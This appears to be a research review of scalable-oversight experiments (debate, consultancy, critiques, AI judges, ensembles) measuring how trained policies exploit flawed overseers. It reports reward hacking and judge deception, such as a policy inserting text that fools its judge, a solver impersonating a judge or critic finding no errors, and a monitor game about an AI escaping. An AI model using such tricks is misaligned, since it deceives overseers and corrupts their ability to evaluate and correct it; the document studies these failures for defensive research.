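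Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, also rose by 13 to 14 points in the three pairings. Macro-F1 alone might overstate the benefit of debate, because it favours judges who use both verdicts and consultancy makes judges agree more.

Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false negatives hardly changed. These figures seem to be percentages of all verdicts rather than of wrong solutions, since balanced accuracy could not otherwise have risen so much. Critics gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

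The researchers suggest that debate helps when two conditions hold: the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critics were only about as good as the judges, and the judges did less checking of their own once they had the critic's claims. The difference can't be explained by checking being easier than producing solutions, because the stronger model was better at checking in all five pairings. But both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones.

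In those three pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have gotten nearly the same labels by asking the critic for its verdict, without a judge. The researchers later found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, even in the larger Qwen pairing, and suspect that judges often adopt the critic's view. Following the critic worked here because the critics were allowed to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. A judge that mostly follows the critic would offer little protection against a critic trained to persuade.

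Consultancy can also make a judge worse. When the team added mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. A higher score with debate than with consultancy is therefore weak evidence that debate helps, unless debate also beats no assistance.

### Overseers with known flaws

In 2025, researchers trained policies against deliberately flawed overseers to test directly whether a policy exploits an overseer's mistakes. They used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. The policy, a language model with 7 billion parameters, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The score is the number of good words the program guesses.

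Suppose the clue is "ocean" and the most similar words are "wave", "ship", "whale" and "salt", in that order. If "whale" is bad and the others are good, the true score is 2. An overseer that overlooks "whale" would count 3, so the policy can gain reward by giving clues that are close to bad words the overseer doesn't check.

The researchers programmed overseers with three kinds of flaw. One skipped two of the good words, another skipped two of the bad words, and a third halved the similarity of two bad words to the clue. They compared three methods of oversight. In the basic method, the overseer estimated the score without help. In consultancy, the policy listed the good words it was aiming for, and the overseer only had to decide whether the guesser would pick them all. In the critique method, a second model, trained alongside the policy, named bad words that would supposedly come before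 one of the listed words, and the overseer only checked those claims. In the example, the critic would name "whale" as coming before "salt", which the overseer could check with a single comparison.

To make exploitation more likely, the researchers also trained policies with an added incentive to fool the overseer. This incentive raised the reward when the flawed overseer rated a clue more highly than a flawless overseer would, and left the reward unchanged when the two agreed.

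| Method | Overseer's flaw | True score, ordinary reward | True score, with incentive to fool the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Overseer alone | Skips good words | 3.06 | 2.71 |
| Overseer alone | Skips bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Overseer alone | Underrates bad words | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | None, or skips good words | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Consultancy | Skips bad words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
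| Consultancy | Underrates bad words | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | None, or skips good or bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Underrates bad words | 2.60 | 2.40 |

For the overseer that skips bad words, critiques give only slightly better results than no assistance after ordinary training (2.95 against 2.78), but much better results with the incentive (2.87 against 1.73). Comparing policies after ordinary training can therefore miss most of the difference in robustness. Exploitation can also be hard to detect from the reward. In one test of the basic method, a moderate incentive lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's score by only about 0.05.

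Neither consultancy nor critiques correct an overseer that underrates bad words, because it still misjudges the comparison it has to make. But the policies lost less under these methods than under the basic one. This may not mean that the methods resist such biases, because they calculated rewards differently and the same incentive may not have been equally strong in each.

Assistance also had drawbacks. With a flawless overseer, the policies trained with critiques scored lower than those trained by the basic method, despite twice as many training steps. They needed about 300 steps to reach a score of 2.7, compared with 200 for consultancy and 50 for the basic method. Each critique step also took about twice as much compute as a consultancy step, because there were two models to train. But the overseer made only 2.25 comparisons per clue with critiques, compared with 4.52 with consultancy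 and 8.96 alone. If the overseer were a person, making fewer comparisons might justify the extra compute.

With critiques, the policy learned an odd habit of listing either all six good words or none, partly because a random critique is less likely to be right when the list is long. Turning a yes-or-no verdict into a reward was difficult. When an accepted list earned one point per word and a rejected list earned nothing, policies listed a single word to reduce the risk of rejection.

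This experiment is a good test of whether a policy exploits a flaw that the assistance leaves uncorrected, but a poor test of how well assistance corrects flaws. The researchers designed each method to either remove a given flaw completely or not affect it. Unlike human overseers, the simulated overseer could also check every critique reliably unless it was biased, so false or obfuscated critiques did no harm.

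### Best-of-N for both sides of a debate

Training a new pair of models for every variant of debate is expensive, so in 2026 researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, used best-of-N sampling instead to see how different rules might behave under optimisation. They took 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals. In the main experiments, the judge was the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B. It was asked whether each solution was right, and the solution's score was the probability it gave to answering "yes" rather than "no".

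The procedure works backwards through a tree of possible debates. Suppose there are two solutions and two critiques of each, with these invented scores from the judge:

| Solution | No critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average with a critic | Lowest with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Without a critic, the proposer does best by choosing B, so optimisation makes its answers worse. With an ordinary critic that picks between the critiques at random, A has the higher average score, so the proposer chooses A. A fully optimised critic always uses the critique that lowers the score most. This reduces the scores to 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and the proposer still chooses A. A stronger critic only matters if it changes which solution scores highest. A rebuttal adds another level to the tree,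 where the proposer picks its best reply to each critique.

The actual trees had 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. The researchers could vary the strength of optimisation without drawing new samples. If $N$ solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$), best-of-$n$ picks the one with rank $k$ with probability

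$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the top solution has an 18% chance of being picked, and the pick has an 89% chance of being among the top ten. The same formula applies to the critic, with the ranking reversed.

On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone led to overoptimisation, with the proposer winning more often but being right less often. Adding a critic reversed this and also reduced overfitting to the judge on the formal proofs. On the puzzles, optimising against the judge alone didn't cause this problem and raised accuracy by about 20 points.

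A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where the proposer won more often. Wrong proofs apparently became easier to defend. Letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate worked better than debate on the proofs but not on the other two tasks.

Optimising the critic or the rebuttal produced no measurable improvement over the unoptimised versions. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the estimates become noisier as the critic's choice narrows to a few critiques. However, stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming questions, mainly by coming up with specific inputs on which the program seemed to fail. On another question, even the best critics couldn't find such an input, and optimising the critic made the result worse.

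One of these cases also shows that a convincing critique may be wrong. The problem was to find the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from one example. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also miscalculated the true value as 6, so it found no contradiction, and the judge's score was 0.59. With a stronger critique, which gave the true value as 4, the score fell to 0. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first neighbour, one step back and, on average, three more to reach the other. The stronger critique therefore gave the judge a false reason for rejecting a formula that was indeed wrong.

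A follow-up analysis suggests that most of the benefit of additional critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over many of them, which makes the estimate of each solution's quality less noisy. This is a simpler mechanism than debate theory assumes. Using the critiques to find the strongest objection added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. If this analysis is right, a developer might get much of the benefit from repeated ordinary critiques, without training a critic to win.

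### Gradual optimisation in an image task

Another 2026 experiment also found that averaging explains much of debate's apparent advantage. It builds on a test in *AI safety via debate*, in which a judge recognises an image from a few visible pixels. The new version divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge only four. In consultancy, one agent named a class, such as the digit 7, and chose the four cells that best supported it. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells to make the judge doubt that class. The agents were search procedures with perfect knowledge of how the judge would respond.

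The researchers varied the agents' strength by having them rank their options and choose at random among the best few. Agents that chose among all their options picked cells at random, while those limited to the top option were as strong as possible. The researchers tested two versions of each of three image datasets, using a frozen judge that had learned to recognise images from random cells.

As the consultant grew stronger, classification accuracy fell on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. With debaters at full strength, accuracy was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with random cells. On one version of the MNIST handwritten digits, for example, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 72.0% with consultancy, but only to about 93% with debate.

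This supports debate less strongly than it appears to. With random cells, the agent names the class that the judge favours on average over every possible set of four cells. Debate between equally strong agents never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. Debate mainly kept the agent from using rare combinations of cells that misled the judge, and a developer could have achieved much the same by averaging the judge's verdicts.

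When the researchers trained the judge on the cells that agents chose, debate's advantage disappeared. On the original MNIST images, consultancy reached 94.4%, debate with two turns 93 to 94%, and debate with four turns 88 to 89%. This supports the idea that refitting a reward model can repair errors that a policy exploits. However, the judge trained on the true classes, and developers don't have correct labels for work that nobody can judge. The task may also be unfavourable to debate, because random cells usually point to the right class, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

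### Larger gaps between judge and policy

A frozen judge falls further behind as the policy improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured general ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Under the Elo system, a player with rating $E_G$ beats one with rating $E_H$ with probability

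$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues gave models separate ratings as overseers and as opponents in four games, because general ability doesn't translate equally into every kind of oversight. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looked for a fault that another model had hidden in a program. In Mafia, villagers tried to identify a secret killer. In Wargames, a monitor tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping. In Debate, a judge chose between two opposing debaters. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed.

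When the overseen model was 400 points stronger, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates generally fell as the gap grew. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, with the number of links chosen to maximize success. Every link must work, so a chain of two links that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 64% of the time. Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half of the time.

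In one encouraging Debate result on a test of truthfulness, more capable models were better judges, and more capable debaters weren't harder to judge. But in Backdoor Code, success at hiding faults rose faster with general ability than success at finding them. This was because stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, not because they were better at concealment. All of the models were following prompts, and training might teach them deceptive strategies that prompting didn't elicit.

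A gap in general ability is also only a rough guide to whether assistance will help. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone and the model it judged solved 62.5%, the widest gap of the five pairings. Yet Gemini 3 Flash was one of the judges that benefited most from debate, perhaps because checking a specific objection to a solution is much easier than solving the puzzle.

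### What best-of-N leaves out

Arcadia Alignment argues that a form of debate has to work under best-of-N to work in reinforcement learning, but that this isn't enough. Best-of-N can only choose among outputs the model already produces. If one output in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, a pool of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including it. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces many more outputs, and once it is rewarded for the trick, it can learn to use it all the time.

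Best-of-N also handles each question separately, whereas training can reinforce a habit that sways the judge on all kinds of questions, like the apologies that one reward model overrated. This makes Arcadia's finding that optimising the critic doesn't help particularly uncertain, since a trained critic might become useful only after the policy has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

The Codenames experiment gives reason to doubt even the claim that success under best-of-N is necessary. It included both a best-of-8 search and language model training. With the overseer that skips bad words and the incentive to fool it, the search reached a true score of 1.12 under the basic method and 1.09 under consultancy, so consultancy seemed to offer no protection. The trained policies scored 1.73 under the basic method and 2.35 under consultancy, which suggests that consultancy did protect against exploitation.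 The search always chose the listed words that earned the most reward, but the trained policies may not have learned to do that. Their training hadn't fully converged, so with more steps they might have found the same exploits.

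## Training a policy against an AI judge that works alone

The cheapest way to use AI in the reward is to have a language model score every output alone, without a person or a critic. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy trained this way earned more and more reward while its accuracy fell, and that adding a critic kept its accuracy near the peak. In 2026, researchers trained policies against better judges, such as ones that reason before scoring, and against panels of several judges to test whether these would give the same protection. None of them also trained a policy on human labels, so their experiments show how AI judges fail but not whether people would have done better.

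### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score straight away. (This Meta and Yale team is not the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2.) Following Gao's method, they treated a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

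The judges without reasoning learned only the scores. The judges with reasoning also learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, and then trained with reinforcement learning on the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold standard's score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's. A score that is 3 points off earns 0.89, and one that is 9 points off earns 0.

The team then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tracked the training judge's scores and the gold standard's on 1,000 new prompts.

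With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from their judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed the gold score to peak higher, but even the largest didn't prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths the team tried. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising along with the judge's score.

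This difference was hard to predict from static tests. The team measured agreement with the gold standard on 738 ordinary outputs using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold score of the policies by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria written by the gold standard | 89.7 | Fell |
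| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less than the large judge without reasoning, but policies trained against it scored far higher on that standard. However, judges that developed their own reasoning did no better than judges without any. Judges that learned from short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, were easier to exploit than judges that wrote about 200, and the best results came from judges that wrote about 980. Running the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policies.

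### When the gold standard is also an AI

The high gold scores were misleading. The team read more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy late in training and found that it had learned a single way of deceiving the judge and used it throughout. The outputs didn't do what the user had asked, but they contained text that led the judge to rate them highly. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that the policies discovered effective tricks around then. Some of the earlier improvement may have been real.

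The judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative outputs. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on another judge. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of outputs, learned a similar deception. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's model wouldn't have.

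The most likely explanation is that the reasoning judges imitated the gold standard so closely that they copied its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses in the judges could then exploit them in the gold standard too. If so, the experiment shows that reasoning makes a judge better at reproducing a particular model's judgments, but not that it makes the judge better at assessing quality.

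A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of real improvement if the gold standard is a language model, especially if the training judge learned from it. Gao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because their proxy and gold models were correlated. The problem also affects the results for the Skywork policies, because language models graded them. Reading the outputs exposed the deception in this case, but a person might miss subtler deception. Where correct answers are known, comparing outputs against them is a safer measure.

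### Approval rises and accuracy does not

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used Qwen3-4B as both the policy and the judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The policy wrote four answers to each training problem, and the judge assessed them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the policy to prefer the accepted answers over the rejected ones, using DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. After training, the judge approved 94% of the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

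Approval has a simple relation to accuracy. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false positive rate. The judge's approval rate is $p = at + (1-a)f$, so it exceeds accuracy by

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals the share of answers that are wrong. It can therefore reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

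| Policy and task | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, school mathematics variants, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

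No judge can break the bound, because approval can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It could fail only in the form used in the table, which uses the policy's accuracy before training and so assumes that training doesn't lower it. The interesting result is how close training came to the bound.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by making it answer in a fixed format with its usual thinking turned off. When Qwen3 models could reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The restriction is meant to imitate tasks at the edge of a policy's ability, but a truly hard task may produce different mistakes.

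A programming experiment without this restriction gives some evidence that the effect is real. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the same model judged them. Picking the program the judge rated highest for each problem raised the share that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's approval and that share from 20 to 59 points.

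The training algorithm doesn't seem to be the cause. When Zhou used the known answers as the reward, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap didn't grow. The policy didn't always exploit the judge. In five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three and didn't rise in the other two.

### Ensembles and panels

One long-standing idea for making a reward more robust is to combine several reward models, which may not all overrate the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in Gao's setting, with another reward model as the gold standard. They averaged the scores, took the lowest, or subtracted a penalty when the reward models disagreed. With best-of-N sampling, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation entirely, but averaging didn't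 when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the same two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

Running several complete reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three separate scoring layers did about as well as three complete reward models.

Combining several AI judges works only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, a panel that requires all three to accept an answer lets through 12.5% of wrong ones, compared with 50% if the judges all make the same mistakes.

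Zhou tested a panel of this kind, with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

| False positive rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three accept | 44% | 55% |
| All three accept, if their mistakes were independent | 24% | 47% |

The policy had trained only against its own judgements, but its wrong answers also became more convincing to the other two judges. Before training, the panel accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers as independent judges would have. After training, even independent judges with these error rates would have accepted almost half. These figures come from the panel's best run, and averaged over three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

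Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, changing how the verdicts are combined can't solve the problem, because the policy can satisfy a rule requiring one approval, a majority or all of them by making wrong answers look more plausible. The argument wouldn't apply if the judges had other evidence, for example if one of them ran the program. Zhou's explanation may also show why the earlier ensembles did better. Reward models trained on the same correct labels may differ largely by chance, so an output that fools one won't necessarily fool the rest.

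### Similar mistakes across models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

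Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they instead agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, and on questions with more than two options it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

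Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41%, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

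Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Future judges may therefore be better individually but less useful as checks on each other in a panel. The researchers didn't train a policy against any of these judges, so their results show only that shared mistakes exist. In Zhou's experiment, a policy exploited them.

### Committing to an answer first

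Zhou had more success by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. When the judge was only told to work out the problem itself before scoring, the false positive rate on the trained policy's answers was still 71.9%. With the matching rule it fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. This test used 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one accepted wrong answer. On all 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer had a similar false positive rate and accepted 97% of right answers.

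If the judge's answer is independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them alone, which gives a ceiling of about 7%. Its false positive rate of 71.9% when told to recompute means that it was not deciding independently. Zhou concludes that the answer it was shown had influenced it. But the new procedure also replaced the judge's discretion with a strict matching rule, so the order of the steps may not account for all of the improvement.

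Zhou also trained policies with the judge's blind solution as the reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. This reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The method needs a judge that can already solve the problem and an answer that can be checked for an exact match. Here the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which was the same model with its reasoning suppressed, could solve only about 20%, so the judge could in effect use its own solutions as an answer key. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points, but increased it for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64 points, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method is least useful on work that neither people nor the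 judge can do, which is where people most need help.

### Judge quality or the gap to the policy

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to exploit. Some think it depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, which is also how Engels and colleagues model oversight, while others think it depends mainly on the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared the two views by training policies on GSM8K in twelve policy-judge combinations, using policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges saw each solution without the correct answer and answered yes or no without reasoning.

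In all eleven combinations where Wang recorded the judge's acceptance rate on new problems, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training. But accuracy never rose by more than 4 points on average, and it often fell. With the weakest OLMo judge, the small policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept almost every answer. The resulting 98-point gap between acceptance and accuracy is larger than the 67 points that Zhou's bound would allow given the starting accuracy.

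Most of the accepted wrong answers came from ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it.

Wang measured how deeply a policy fooled its judge by the share of the possible increase in false positives that had occurred:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

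where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the false positive rate before training. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, $h$ is 0.5. Across the twelve combinations, the average of $h$ late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC before training, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Policies thus fooled the more discerning judges less deeply. The correlation with the gap between judge and policy was only −0.30, and its interval included zero.

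A comparison that Wang chose in advance also counts against the gap as the explanation. He defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. It was 2.40 for the small policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The small policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy did, though it should have taken longer if a wide gap gave protection.

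Twelve combinations are too few to decide between the two explanations. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, so the explanations make similar predictions. The interval for the difference between their correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and the true uncertainty is greater because combinations that share a judge or a policy aren't independent. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many problems as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy.

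Wang also trained both policies with the known answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it failed to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance. The short training runs may therefore explain why it did not improve under the judges, but they do not explain its steep losses with the weakest ones.

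Judges of similar size also differed widely. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, $h$ reached 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. All the judges were small, and people can check school mathematics fairly reliably, so human labels would probably have given a better reward here, though nobody has tested this. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the analyses and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang says he checked the results.

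### Accuracy and exposure

Despite Wang's correlation, the most accurate judge may not always be the best choice. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that compare the policy's answer with a correct one, which should be an easier task. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge had a higher false positive rate on certain answers with no real content, which ordinary accuracy tests rarely include.

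One proposed measure is a flaw's exposure, which is how often the policy produces a given kind of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a policy gives 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, that kind earns about three rewards per step. If another kind makes up only 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of those, it earns about one. The policy should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

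In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. However, the researchers had planted answers with these flaws in the policy's fine-tuning data, because the policy almost never produced them by itself. In three runs without planted answers, the policy didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw exploited, since training changes what the policy produces.

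The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted answers and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. GRPO rewards an output for scoring higher than the others in its group. On an easy problem most of the others are right, so an empty answer that the judge accepts gains little. On a hard problem the empty answer may be the only one that earns any reward, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that it then counts about 2.6 times as much in training.

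## Training a policy through debate

A frozen judge doesn't improve while a policy trains against it, but a critic can. If the same model is both policy and critic, what it learns about the task may also help it find mistakes, and the judge can read its objections before deciding. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with training against the same judge alone. In a smaller experiment from the same year, debate also made the policy more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

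### One training step

The policy in the DeepMind experiment was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The task was competition mathematics, similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The team knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

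The policy played two roles under different prompts. As the solver, it wrote a solution ending in a final answer. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. It reasoned privately before each turn. The judge saw only the problem, the solution and the critique before deciding whether the final answer was right.

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. If a share $r$ of them favoured the solver, the solver's reward was $r$ and the critic's was $1-r$. Suppose a wrong solution convinces an unaided judge every time. Its reward is 1, while a right solution that wins seven of the eight verdicts gets only 0.875. If a critique then turns five verdicts against the wrong solution, its reward drops to 0.375 and the critic gets 0.625. Training then favours the right solution, as long as its reward stays above 0.375 when it is critiqued too.

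For each problem, the training procedure randomly chose either the solution turn or the critique turn. If it chose the solution, the policy wrote several solutions and one critique of each. If it chose the critique, the policy wrote one solution and several critiques of it. Only the chosen turn contributed to the update, so about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and the other half trained the same model to critique solutions.

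The baseline used the same judge without a critic. For the upper reference line, an answer checker replaced the judge.

### Accuracy and judge quality

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The estimate that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap is less certain than the two-point gain, because the upper end of the gap, the peak with known answers, comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap if the true peak were 75.9%, and a third if it were 79%.

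Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also took each run's peak from the best stretch of its accuracy curve. This may have helped debate slightly, because a run that stays near its peak for longer has more chances of a stretch that scores high by luck.

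The more important difference appeared after the peak, when the baseline policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

The reward in a two-player game can stay stable while both players improve at the same rate, so the team matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for about the first 25%. There was no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

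The baseline solver learned to write passages as if it were the judge or a critic who had found no errors. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

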